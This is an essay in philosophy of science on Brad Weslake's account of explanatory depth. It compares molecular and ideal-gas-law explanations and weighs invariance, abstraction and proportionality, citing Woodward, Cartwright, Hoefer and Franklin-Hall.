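# Weslake on explanatory depth, invariance and abstraction

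## Explanatory depth and the levels of science

In philosophy of science, explanatory depth is a respect in which one explanation can have more explanatory value than another. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, count Newton's explanation of the tides and Maxwell's explanation of the propagation of light as deep. Their example of a shallow explanation is that some salt dissolved because someone put it in water, which explains something, but not very much. People often make such comparisons, but it is harder to say what the difference consists in. Hitchcock and Woodward complained that philosophers had written a lot about explanation but had rarely tried to answer this question systematically.

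Comparing the depth of two explanations becomes contentious when they come from different sciences. A psychologist explains what someone does by citing beliefs and desires, and a chemist explains a reaction by citing bonds. In principle, a physicist could explain the same events by tracking particles. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, argued that in at least one respect the physicist's explanation is not always the deeper one, even though it is the most fundamental.

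### One gas, two explanations

Weslake relies on a single example from James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. A cylinder with a movable piston holds a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, at temperature T and pressure P. Someone draws the piston back, and the gas expands to a larger volume V′ while a heat source keeps its temperature at T. The task is to explain why the pressure settles at its new value, P′.

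The new pressure is the explanandum, the fact to be explained. There are two very different candidates for the explanans, which is whatever one cites to explain that fact.

The microscopic explanans starts from the position and momentum of every molecule just before the piston moves. One then uses the laws of collision to follow each molecule, and adds up the momentum that all the molecules transfer to the walls. Position and momentum take three numbers each, so the starting point alone is a list of about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Nobody will ever write this list down, but Weslake's argument does not require it, because he is comparing ideally complete explanations, the best that each science could give in terms of its own variables, rather than the ones scientists actually have.

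The macroscopic explanans is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. If the piston's movement expands one mole of gas at 300 kelvin from 25 litres to 50, the law gives a pressure of about 100 kilopascals before and 50 after. Physicists can also explain why such a crude description is enough. Given the laws of collision, almost every molecular arrangement compatible with the initial pressure, temperature and volume leads to a gas that fills the chamber evenly at the same pressure P′. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, meaning that their share of the total is nil.

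Unlike rival hypotheses, these two explanations can both be right. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, illustrate the difference with a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of the fire, and very probably only one of them is right. A lightning strike and a changing climate can both be right, because they explain the fire at different levels. The molecular and gas-law explanations of P′ are also at different levels, and both are true, so the remaining question is whether one is better.

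They also share a form. Hitchcock and Woodward write it in three lines:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The first line, which Weslake calls the particular component of the explanation, gives the actual values of some variables. The second, the general component, states a generalization linking those variables to Y. The third is the conclusion, the explanandum. In the macroscopic explanation, the particular component is that there is one mole of gas at 300 kelvin in 50 litres, and the general component is the gas law, solved for pressure. In the microscopic explanation, the particular component is the enormous list, and the general component is the laws of mechanics. Weslake's proposal depends on distinguishing the two components. He thinks earlier accounts of depth concerned only how general the second line is. He adds another dimension, abstraction,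 which is the range of possible systems to which the whole explanation applies, including its first line.

### Fundamentalism and autonomy

Weslake defines fundamentalism as the view that other sciences cannot explain more deeply than fundamental physics in any dimension of depth. Autonomy, the denial of fundamentalism, is the view that they can in at least one dimension, and that this dimension is the salient one in some contexts. "Other sciences" covers everything apart from fundamental physics, including economics and biology but also the thermodynamics of a gas in a cylinder.

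Autonomy is a much weaker claim than its name suggests, because it allows depth to have several dimensions and requires a higher-level explanation to be deeper in only one. It is independently plausible that there might be several, since Strevens, in *Depth*, distinguishes two things people mean by a deep explanation: that it reaches far down towards the physical level, or that it is general. A defender of autonomy can concede that the molecular explanation of P′ is deeper in the first sense without giving up the claim.

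Autonomy is also compatible with physics explaining everything. Weslake names Hilary Putnam and Robert Batterman as philosophers who argue, for very different reasons, that other sciences can explain phenomena that fundamental physics cannot, but he does not need that view. Autonomy could still be true even if the molecule-by-molecule derivation of P′ were a flawless explanation.

Fundamentalism does not by itself imply that chemists should abandon their explanations, or that these are not explanations at all. But people do use it as a premise in arguments for those conclusions, a style of argument that the philosopher Ned Block named the "reductionist cruncher". This is partly why Weslake thinks fundamentalism is worth refuting.

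Even with the bar this low, Weslake's case for autonomy is complicated by the fact that he does not argue from neutral premises. He finds autonomy attractive in itself and in keeping with how the sciences work, and in the first half of his paper he requires an account of depth to yield it. He objects to rival accounts because they lead to fundamentalism. A reader who already suspects that fundamentalism is true will not count this as an objection, and will want an independent reason to consider the new dimension a kind of depth.

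### Interventions and invariance

The rival account that Weslake takes most seriously is the one in Hitchcock and Woodward, and it rests on the idea of an intervention. Their own everyday example is a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertilizer X₂ it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U stands for unknown sources of error. Say that a₁ comes to two centimetres of height for every extra litre of water a week. To find out whether the water really makes that difference, one would like to change the water and nothing else. An intervention is an idealized manipulation of just this kind: it changes one variable and affects others only through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change "surgical" and sets out four conditions for it, which are easy to picture in a garden:

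- The manipulation alone must fix the amount of water, so the gardener has to keep the rain off.
- It must not affect the plant's height by some other route, as a high-pressure hose would if it damaged the stem.
- It must not itself result from something that affects height independently. A gardener who waters more in sunny weeks will credit the water with what the sun did.
- It must leave the other causes of height, such as the fertilizer, as they were.

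If the formula correctly gives the height the plant would have had with a litre more or a litre less, it answers what Woodward calls a what-if-things-had-been-different question, or w-question. On this account, to explain something is to answer such questions, and a generalization can do that without being a law of nature. This differs from the older theory of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 described an explanation as a sound deductive argument with a law among its premises. The formula for the plant has many exceptions, and no botanist would call it a law, but the gardener can still use it to learn something about what the height depends on.

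It does so only within limits. Pour the whole season's water on the plant on the last day and it will not shoot up. Move it to very different soil and the numbers may no longer fit. Invariance is the degree to which a generalization keeps holding under interventions and changes of background conditions, and the plant formula has rather little of it. (Interventions carry most of the weight here. Any true generalization survives some changes in the background, such as a change in the price of tea in China, and that does nothing to make it explanatory.)

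Hitchcock and Woodward therefore argue that the more invariant a generalization is, the deeper the explanation it gives. A theory of the physiology of plant growth would hold in conditions where the simple formula fails, so it would explain the plant's height more deeply. They rank equations for gases the same way. The ideal gas law fails for a strongly compressed gas, where the size of the molecules and the attraction between them matter. Van der Waals's equation allows for both, so it holds over a wider range and gives the deeper explanation. This is a sensible way to rank a better theory of gases above a worse one. Weslake objects that if the ranking is extended down to fundamental physics, its laws always come first, so fundamentalism would follow if depth were only a matter of invariance. He adds, fairly, that Hitchcock and Woodward never claimed that invariance is all there is to depth.

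### The dispute over reduction

This disagreement about depth rests on an older one about whether the other sciences reduce to physics. Two terms from the older debate, supervenience and multiple realizability, recur in Weslake's argument. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, though it may sell for less at auction. Similarly, two samples of gas that match molecule for molecule, in matching containers, cannot differ in pressure. The reverse does not hold, since two samples at the same pressure can have their molecules in quite different places. Pressure is therefore multiply realizable, meaning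 that many different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level state. Temperature is another example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something different in a plasma, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* points out that an AND gate, the computer component that gives a 1 only when both its inputs are 1, could be built from electrical switches or from cats and mice.

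Block (1996) recounts the history of this debate in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. In 1958 Oppenheim and Putnam arranged the sciences in layers, from elementary particles up through molecules and cells to individuals and societies, and argued that each layer reduces to the one below. On the standard analysis, published by Ernest Nagel in 1961, a theory reduces to a lower one when its terms can be defined in the lower theory's vocabulary and its laws can then be explained by the lower theory's laws. Putnam soon changed his mind. He argued in 1967 that if an octopus and a human being can both be in pain although their nervous systems have little in common, then pain is not a single kind of brain state and cannot be defined as reduction requires. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science above physics. Most English-speaking philosophers considered the matter settled for decades,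 until Jaegwon Kim reopened it by asking why a list of all the possible realizers could not serve as a definition.

Putnam also had an argument about explanation specifically, and it is the closest to Weslake's. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on a side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on a side, with a face diagonal of about 1.33 inches, passes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam held that the shapes and sizes explain this. He thought that a description of every particle in the peg and the board does not explain it, or is at best a terrible explanation, because nearly everything in the description is irrelevant.

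Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, was not persuaded by Putnam. The peg's green paint doesn't explain why it fails to fit the round hole, because the colour plays no causal part, but the peg's particles do play one. A description of them may give far more detail than Putnam wanted, but, as Sober puts it, "There is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all." Similarly, he argues that when scientists find out which ingredients of cigarette smoke are carcinogenic, they learn why smoking causes cancer, even if different brands contain different carcinogens.

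This reply seems right to me, within its limits, and it seriously weakens the claim that lower-level detail fails to explain.

It leaves open whether the two explanations are equally good, which is the question Weslake addresses. He can grant that the particles explain the peg's behavior and the molecules explain the pressure, and still hold that the higher-level explanation is deeper in one dimension. He also agrees with Sober in rejecting Putnam's strongest claim, that for some explananda the more general explanation is better in every context.

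Sober and Weslake still disagree about whether the higher-level explanation's advantage is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* quotes Sober's remark that "illumination is to some degree in the eye of the beholder", whereas the completeness of physical explanation is supposed to be objective. If Sober is right, people may prefer the gas law only because they find it easier to follow. Weslake wants an advantage that would remain even for someone who could follow the molecular explanation just as easily.

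Whether fundamentalism or autonomy is true affects the standing of the other sciences. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, identifies the wish to preserve cognitive psychology as an independent discipline as a core motivation for the arguments against reduction. If fundamentalism is true, one could still defend psychology or chemistry because nobody can do the physics, but that defence would fail for anyone with a finished physics and unlimited computing power. If autonomy is true, even they would have a reason to keep the other sciences, because some of those sciences' explanations would be deeper in a respect that physics cannot match.

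Opinion mostly favors autonomy. Robertson and Wilson say the view that the best explanations need not be found at the fundamental level has gradually become orthodoxy, though some of their contributors doubt that talk of levels is useful at all. Multiple realizability is more contested. Polger reports growing doubts about how common it is, and one disputed case concerns ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could apparently still see, so sight seemed to have a new realizer. But they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. These doubts matter for Weslake's view that autonomy is widespread because multiple realizability is. They bear much more on psychology than on his main example, since the molecules of a gas at a given temperature and pressure can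 plainly be arranged in a vast number of ways.

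## Why range of invariance ranks fundamental physics deepest

Weslake argues that two accounts of depth lead to fundamentalism. One is Hitchcock and Woodward's, which measures depth by invariance. The other is a repaired version of Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological account. He starts with the second, where he thinks the contemporary debate about explanation rightly begins.

### Three laws for one arrangement of planets

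Suppose astronomers want to explain why the planets stand in a certain configuration, E, tonight. They know the positions and momenta of the planets relative to the sun at some earlier time. Call this list P. To deduce E from P they need a generalization, and Weslake considers three:

- L1: Newton's laws of motion.
- L2: Kepler's laws, which describe the planets' elliptical paths round the sun and how fast they move along them.
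- L3: Whenever P, then E.

Each of these, added to P, yields E. (This is slightly idealized. Newton's laws of motion yield planetary orbits only with his law of gravitation, and Kepler's laws yield E only approximately, because they leave out the planets' pull on one another.) Intuitively, L1 gives a deeper explanation than L2, and L2 a deeper one than L3. But on the deductive-nomological account, an argument explains an event by giving us grounds to expect it, and someone who accepts P and L3 has as much reason to expect E as someone who accepts P and L1. Hempel could exclude L3 by objecting that it is not a law, but that would not explain why Newton's laws explain E more deeply than Kepler's.

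Hempel remarked in passing in 1959 that laws also allow predictions about situations other than the one at hand. Weslake turns this remark into a measure, scope, which is the range of possible systems to which a law or generalization applies. L3 applies to a single arrangement of planets. Kepler's laws apply to that arrangement and many others, and Newton's apply to all of those and to cannonballs and pendulums. Each range contains the one before it, so we can rank them without counting systems. Because scope concerns possible systems, a law does not gain scope merely by having many actual instances.

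This gives the right order for the three laws, but it also ranks physics as deeper than every other science, which is a problem for the autonomy of those sciences. Physicists aim at laws that cover every physically possible event, whereas chemists and economists aim to cover only some of them. If depth is scope, no law of supply and demand can be as deep as the laws governing the particles in the buyers and sellers.

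### Six ways to be more invariant

Hitchcock and Woodward reject scope as a measure of depth, so one might expect them to escape this result. They ask how a generalization would fare under changes to the very system whose behaviour we want to explain. Take a stone that someone drops from a height of 44.1 metres and that lands three seconds later. The explanation fits their three-line form, with a single X:

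X = 44.1 (the height in metres)

Y = g(X) = √(X / 4.9)

Therefore Y = √(44.1 / 4.9) = 3 (the time in seconds)

The second line is Galileo's law of free fall, and its invariance determines how deep the explanation is. Hitchcock and Woodward describe seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. Weslake regroups them into six and names them:

- Accuracy is closeness to the truth within a given range. Gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator, so one can improve Galileo's law by replacing 4.9 with a figure measured on the spot.
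- Robustness is the width of the range of interventions under which the generalization holds. Newton's laws go wrong for objects moving at close to the speed of light, and special relativity does not.
- Continuity is the absence of gaps in that range. Hitchcock and Woodward doctor Galileo's law by adding (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) to the height h. The extra term is zero at the chosen heights h₀ to hₙ, so the doctored law is right there and wrong everywhere in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day.
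- Stability is continuity around the actual value. A formula that held at exactly 44.1 metres and then from 100 metres to 200 would give the right time for this stone, but not the time it would have taken from 45.
- Insensitivity means that it matters less how someone carries out the intervention. A plant formula with a separate variable for each week's water is less sensitive than one that uses only the season's total.
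- Portability is the range of background conditions under which the generalization holds. On Mars the stone would take nearly five seconds to land, but Galileo's law still gives three. Newton's laws give the right answer on both planets, because the planet's mass and radius enter the calculation as variables.

Hitchcock and Woodward think that turning a background condition into a variable, as Newton did, is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, because to explain something is to show what it depends on. Their second example is from genetics. Biologists use the Hardy-Weinberg law to calculate genotype frequencies in the next generation from gene frequencies in this one. The law assumes random mating, no migration, no mutation and no differences in fitness. Population geneticists also have more complicated equations that include migration and the other factors as variables,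 so these equations still hold when migrants arrive.

The six varieties can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward say that old-fashioned institutional economics often describes firms accurately but explains very little, while the modern theory of industrial organization explains much more but describes particular firms less accurately. They suggest that accuracy may be a separate virtue from depth, and Weslake agrees that a more accurate generalization is not necessarily deeper. He also allows that the weight each variety deserves may vary with context.

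This might seem to leave room for the other sciences, since a biologist could simply weight the varieties differently from a physicist. But no weighting can help if the fundamental laws come first on every count. Suppose one could score a generalization on each variety, from v₁ to v₆, and the context supplied weights w₁ to w₆, none of them negative, so that

depth = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₆v₆

If the fundamental laws score at least as high as the gas law on every variety v, their total is at least as high whatever the weights are. The totals are equal only if all the weight falls on varieties where the scores are equal. Equal totals are consistent with fundamentalism, which is only the claim that no other science explains more deeply than fundamental physics.

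Weslake has a simple reason for thinking that the fundamental laws come first on every count. In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward treats laws of nature as one kind of invariant generalization, and on that view the fundamental laws are naturally those that would hold under any physically possible change. If so, they are exact and hold in every physically possible state. They also hold however a state is brought about, because the full list of positions and momenta includes everything that affects what happens next, and there are no background conditions left to vary. The gas law does worse on several of these counts. It is never quite exact for a real gas, it fails once the gas condenses into a liquid, and it does not hold while the gas is still rushing into the space behind the piston.

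Not every theory of laws makes them this invariant. Weslake mentions David Lewis's, on which the laws are, roughly, the generalizations that best combine simplicity and strength in summarizing everything that actually happens. If very different things had happened, the best summary might have been different too. Newton's laws permit a universe containing only one particle drifting in a straight line, but the best summary of that universe would be much simpler than Newton's laws. A follower of Lewis can therefore deny that the fundamental laws would survive every change they permit. But the gas law would not survive many of the same changes either, so this does little to show that it is as invariant as the fundamental laws.

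Weslake's negative argument then runs as follows:

1. An adequate account of depth must allow other sciences to explain more deeply than fundamental physics in at least one respect.
2. The laws of fundamental physics apply to a wider range of possible systems than the generalizations of any other science.
3. So if depth were only scope, no other science could explain more deeply than fundamental physics.
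4. The laws of fundamental physics are at least as invariant as any other generalization, in all six ways.
5. So if depth were only invariance, no other science could explain more deeply than fundamental physics.
6. Therefore depth is not only scope, and it is not only invariance.

Combining scope and invariance would not help either, since physics ranks highest on both. A committed fundamentalist will reject the first premise. The second and fourth premises are supposed to be acceptable to everyone, and both assume that the fundamental laws hold everywhere.

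### Do the laws of physics hold everywhere?

Weslake treats this as a very plausible empirical assumption but acknowledges that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies it. In *Introduction*, a short summary of her book *The Dappled World*, Cartwright argues that the evidence for even the best physical theories supports laws only with the large proviso that nothing happens that the theory's vocabulary cannot represent. Physicists testing a law and engineers building a microchip both take great care to shut out any influence they do not know how to model. Their successes are good evidence that the law holds when such influences are absent, but Cartwright thinks they are not evidence for more than that.

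One of Cartwright's examples, taken from Otto Neurath, is a thousand-mark banknote that flutters about in a public square and lands far from where it started. Defenders of Newton's second law, F = ma, will reply that the wind also pushed it. But nobody can derive the wind's forces on a floppy piece of paper from physical theory. We can only infer the forces that would have produced the banknote's path, and then trust that they were really there. Cartwright thinks it better to conclude that the law does not cover the case.

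Another of her examples is the planetary system, which she counts as a "nomological machine", a fixed arrangement of parts that behaves regularly as long as nothing interferes. So on her view, the success of L1 in Weslake's planetary case is good evidence about well-shielded systems but poor evidence about banknotes.

In *For Fundamentalism*, Hoefer defends universal laws against Cartwright. By "fundamentalism" he means only that true laws govern matter at all places and times. Weslake accepts that but rejects fundamentalism about explanation. Hoefer's best example is the hydrogen atom, for which physicists can solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly. The solution predicts a stable atom, whereas classical physics predicts that the atom collapses, and the differences between its energy levels match the energies of the light that hydrogen emits. A hydrogen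 atom floating in a living room is much the same as one in a spectrometer, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same law governs both. Cartwright asks for a worked-out model before she will extend a law to a new case. Hoefer thinks that this is in effect a demand to reduce all the other sciences to physics, and that a believer in universal laws need not provide such a reduction.

In a reply printed with Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright objects that hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences. Physicists can represent some of these influences in the theory's terms, but that does not show that they can represent them all.

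Hoefer does not think that quantum mechanics or general relativity is strictly true, so he defends their ideal future replacement. He concedes that if physics had nothing better to come than today's theories, Cartwright's picture would be the more accurate one. Lawrence Sklar, whom Weslake also cites, goes further and argues that present quantum field theory is nearly true in every domain. Cartwright wrote in *Reply*, her response to three commentators on the book, that "the case is still out," and she expects it to stay out for a very long time.

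Cartwright's doubts threaten Weslake's reason for looking for a new dimension of depth, but they strengthen the case for autonomy. One of Hoefer's examples is petrol burning in a car engine, inside a cylinder with a piston, much like Weslake's gas. Hoefer supposes that Cartwright would not accept that Schrödinger's equation holds there until someone produced a suitable model. If the equation did fail in the engine while some rougher law about gases held, physics would no longer rank first on portability, and the fourth premise would be false. But this would not help a fundamentalist, because the rougher law would then explain more deeply in at least one respect, which is all that autonomy requires. Hoefer's concession does not weaken Weslake's argument, since Weslake is also comparing ideally complete explanations.

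### Answers that nobody has worked out

One can also accept that the laws are universal but resist the step from invariance to fundamentalism, as Woodward (2018) does in replying directly to Weslake in *Explanatory autonomy*. On his view, an explanation answers a w-question only if it shows how the explanandum depends on the factors it cites. The standard model of particle physics therefore does not answer questions about share prices, because nobody has derived anything about the stock market from it, though it may imply everything there is to know about the subject. Similarly, Richard Feynman remarked in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for explaining it.

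Woodward insists that this is not just a matter of human limitations. Proving a theorem is objectively different from knowing that a proof exists, even if our abilities affect which proofs we find.

Woodward is right that implying answers differs from exhibiting them, and the difference means that scientists can use invariance to rank the explanations they have without always deferring to physics. This is a weaker reply to Weslake, because he imagines the physics written out in full. A full physical account of the gas, covering every starting arrangement of its molecules, would exhibit the answers as well as imply them. Woodward also defends proportionality, the requirement that a cited cause contain enough detail to account for its effect and no more, but again as a guide for choosing among explanations that people can produce. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks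 Problem*, is more optimistic about interventionism and argues that it naturally favours moderately abstract explanations.

### Generality across other systems

Weslake concludes that depth involves more than invariance. This is consistent with Hitchcock and Woodward, who also say that depth is not one-dimensional, and Weslake presents his view as fully compatible with their theory of explanation. His proposal about abstraction is harder to reconcile with what they wrote. Abstraction concerns how many possible systems an explanation covers, and Hitchcock and Woodward called generality across systems other than the one at hand the wrong sort for an account of depth.

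Part of their case resembles Weslake's own puzzle about the planets. On Hempel's view, explaining an event means showing that we should have expected it, so any law that covers the event serves equally well, whatever its scope. But if explanation aims to answer w-questions, invariance matters, because a more invariant generalization lets us answer more of them.

They also describe cases in which wider scope does not bring greater depth. Combining Galileo's law with the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, gives a result that covers both falling stones and gases. But it explains the stone's three-second fall no better than Galileo's law alone. Another example is the generalization that the radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about three kelvin in every region of space. One can use it to derive the temperature of each region,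 but it gives no information about what would have made any of them hotter or colder.

They direct their last case against Philip Kitcher's view that to explain is to unify. It involves two imaginary neural circuits. Animals from snails to humans have the circuit N1, and only one species of snail has N2. The generalizations about the two circuits could hold under exactly the same interventions, and then it would be odd to say that those about N1 explain more deeply just because more animals have it.

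Weslake can accept the verdict in each case. The law that joins stones to gases contains a part that doesn't help explain the fall, and he rules out range gained in that way, as he does for L4, a gerrymandered law of his own. The derivation of the radiation's temperature answers no w-questions, so it is not an explanation, and abstraction is only meant to rank explanations. For the neural circuits, he counts possible systems instead of actual ones. N1 is more common than N2, but there are presumably just as many possible ways for an animal to have either. This reply is the least secure, since he also says that there is probably no measure of abstraction and has doubts about comparing explanations of different things. Still, the example depends on how many animals actually have each circuit, which Weslake agrees is irrelevant.

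So Weslake contradicts Hitchcock and Woodward's general statement but none of their examples. They still disagree about the gas. Almost any other starting arrangement of the molecules at the same temperature and volume would have led to the same pressure, P′. These rearrangements are hypothetical changes to the same system, so Hitchcock and Woodward cannot dismiss them as being about other systems. But they hold that a generalization explains by showing how the explanandum would have been different, and here it would have been the same. Weslake counts the rearrangements in favour of the gas-law explanation anyway.

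## Whether higher-level explanations supply something missing from lower-level ones

The rearrangements might make the gas law a better explanation for a simpler reason than Weslake's. If the gas law carries information about them that the molecular explanation lacks, that alone would make it better in one respect, and we would not need to add a new dimension of depth. Alternatively, the molecular explanation may be worse because it contains too much, and so violates proportionality.

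### Information about what would have happened anyway

Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, discuss a widespread assumption that, other things being equal, an explanation is better the closer it is to the details of what produced the event. Their own view, explanatory ecumenism, is the one Weslake calls autonomy. They had the social sciences in mind, and Mäki (2003), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, describes their ecumenism as designed to justify social explanations of different grains, including those that cite social structures and those that cite people's rational choices.

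As Weslake reconstructs their argument, a higher-level explanation supplies a special kind of counterfactual, namely that the explanandum would still have occurred if the actual microscopic history had not. The molecular explanation of P′ describes the actual history, and the gas law adds that P′ did not depend on it.

Some counterfactuals of this kind explain nothing. Suppose a woman switches on a lamp a second before a timer would have done so. The lamp would have come on without her, but the timer doesn't help explain why it came on. To exclude such cases, Jackson and Pettit adopt David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its actual causal history. The counterfactual must hold because of what that history was like, and the timer is not part of the history of the lamp coming on.

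Weslake thinks this reply concedes the point. By hypothesis, the molecular explanation describes the gas's entire actual causal history. If the counterfactual holds because of what that history was like, then the molecular explanation already implies the counterfactual.

Woodward made a similar claim about the gas in *Making Things Happen*. He granted that the microscopic explanation answers a great many w-questions, but thought it doesn't answer ours, which is under what conditions the pressure would have differed from P′. The gas law does answer it. For example, if the gas had been at 330 kelvin instead of 300, one mole in 50 litres would have had a pressure of about 55 kilopascals instead of 50.

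Weslake replies that the information supposedly missing from lower-level explanations is either modal (what would have happened if things had been different) or taxonomic (how to classify what did happen). He argues that the modal information is not missing and that the taxonomic information is not explanatory.

Weslake's argument about modal information starts from the way Woodward derives the macroscopic explanation, by applying the laws of collision to a range of starting arrangements of the molecules. Whatever the macroscopic explanation implies about other temperatures and volumes therefore comes from the microscopic laws. The microscopic explanation already includes those laws as its general component, and they give a definite result for any other starting arrangement, or definite probabilities if they are not deterministic. Weslake then adds what he calls a reasonable form of physicalism,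 on which every question in other terms, such as temperature, corresponds to some question about the physical variables. It follows that the microscopic explanation implies an answer to every w-question about physically possible changes to the gas.

One could still make the microscopic explanation lack something by removing its laws, leaving only a record of which molecule hit which. The gas law would then contain information that the record lacks. Weslake calls this a Pyrrhic victory, because the explanations of fundamental physics do contain laws, and a defender of autonomy has to compare the gas law with those explanations.

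Taxonomic information would be something like a rule for which molecular states count as a pressure of 50 kilopascals. Woodward suggested at one point that the microscopic explanation lacks the link between microscopic and macroscopic variables. Weslake finds this puzzling, since the last step of that explanation adds up the momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls, and the sum gives the pressure. The explanation needs this step to answer why the pressure is P′, and once it is included, nothing would be missing. On the interventionist view, a rule for classifying states is also not explanatory, because it answers no w-question.

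Weslake extends this verdict to the idea that the other sciences "capture patterns" that physics misses. That seems too quick, because if we say that a vast number of molecular arrangements all lead to the same pressure, we are saying what would have happened in each of them, which is a clear case of modal information. A better reply for Weslake would be that physics implies the pattern too.

### Implying an answer and providing it

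The weak point in this argument is the step from what an explanation implies to what it provides, since Woodward counts only the answers that an explanation exhibits. The microscopic explanation he describes includes a derivation for only one arrangement of the molecules. Its laws determine what would have happened with every other arrangement, but the explanation does not include those derivations.

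Weslake's appeal to ideally complete explanations fairly answers the claim that the gas law contains a fact about the gas that physics leaves out. But it does not show that an explanation's depth depends only on what it implies and not on what it makes explicit. Woodward now agrees that no modal information is missing but denies that this settles much.

Translating questions about temperature into questions about molecules raises a smaller difficulty. The question "What if the gas had been at 330 kelvin?" doesn't specify a particular arrangement of molecules. The laws lead to a pressure of 55 kilopascals for nearly all the arrangements it allows, but not for a few. Answering "55" means ignoring these exceptions. They form a set of measure zero, but this justifies ignoring them only if that measure is the right way to weigh the possibilities, and the laws of collision alone don't determine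 how to weigh them. A defender of the missing-information view could therefore claim that the microscopic explanation lacks something. But the gas law doesn't supply a measure either, and if physicists need one to connect molecules with temperatures, they can add it to the physics.

The argument also depends on physicalism. If psychological or economic facts could vary while all the physical facts stayed the same, there could be questions about minds and markets that no physical explanation answers. Weslake acknowledges in a footnote that accepting this possibility could secure autonomy, and that the philosopher Barry Loewer interprets Jerry Fodor as having done so. But if this were the only way to secure autonomy, a physicalist would have to give up either physicalism or the claim that psychological explanations are deeper, and Weslake wants to keep both.

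Even if the gas law did supply the extra information that the pressure is independent of the exact arrangement of the molecules, Jansson and Saatsi (2017) argue in *Explanatory Abstractions* that such information is not what makes an explanation explanatory. Their main example is a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. She would fail whatever strawberries were made of and whatever the laws of physics were, so some philosophers have concluded that the explanation works by showing how little the failure depends on.

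But the arithmetic also shows what the failure does depend on, which is the number of strawberries. With two fewer or one more, the mother could have succeeded. Jansson and Saatsi test which kind of information matters by imagining three versions of the explanation:

- We learn only that, as a matter of mathematical necessity, 23 strawberries cannot be shared equally among three. It is not clear that this explains her failure.
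- We also learn that 24 could be. This may explain it, but only thinly.
- We have the general arithmetic of dividing by three, and can say what would have happened with any number of strawberries. This is a good explanation.

All three explanations are equally independent of the physics of strawberries, yet each explains more than the one before. Jansson and Saatsi conclude that the improvement comes from information about dependence. They distinguish three ways an explanation can be abstract. It may apply whatever the objects are made of, whatever the laws of nature are, or whatever value the explanatory variable takes, such as 22 strawberries instead of 23. They argue that only the last contributes to explanatory power.

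The test shows that information about dependence matters, but it is weaker evidence that independence doesn't matter, because independence never varies in the test. A better test would vary independence while holding the information about dependence fixed. Comparing the two explanations of the gas comes close to this if Weslake is right that the molecular explanation already implies every answer the gas law gives. In that case, anyone who still finds the gas law deeper in some respect must think that something besides dependence contributes to depth.

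### Yablo's pigeon

Proportionality may be a different kind of advantage, since an explanation could be better because it leaves out detail. In the standard example, from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at no others, sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems true both that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet and that it pecked because the target was red. But the second explanation seems better, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

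Woodward turned this thought into a principle for choosing causal variables, which Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, quotes in full. It has two parts:

(a) The explanation must convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different.

(b) It must convey only such information, so that no two states of the cause go with the same state of the effect.

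If the alternatives are "scarlet" and "not scarlet", the explanation violates (a), because it wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at crimson. A list of every shade and whether the pigeon pecks at it would be accurate but would violate (b), because it distinguishes scarlet from crimson when the difference does not affect the pecking. The alternatives "red" and "not red" satisfy both (a) and (b).

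Franklin-Hall objects that the principle has given the intuitive verdict so far only because we have considered the wrong competitors. Suppose the alternatives are "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the information is accurate, and each state of the cause goes with a different state of the effect. This explanation therefore satisfies the principle as well as "red" does. We can build such a rival for any event by pairing the exact state that preceded it, even down to the last particle, with any other exact state that would have led to a different outcome. The principle cannot favour the higher-level explanation, because some low-level competitor always does equally well.

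The obvious repair is to require that the explanation cover all the possibilities, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity, but this requirement can favor uninformative explanations. "Scarlet or cyan" leaves out green, purple and every other shade. But "red" also leaves out possibilities if the pigeon pecks when someone offers it food, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. The most exhaustive cause is then that the pigeon saw red, or was offered food, or was tickled, or had its cerebellum stimulated. Knowing only that one of these things happened tells us very little about why the pigeon pecked.

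She makes the same point with rabbits. An ecologist might explain a fall in the rabbit population by a rise in the number of foxes. Floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and an earthquake that collapsed the warrens could each have had the same effect. An exhaustive explanation would have to cite a single factor that covers all these causes, and no ecologist would want such an explanation.

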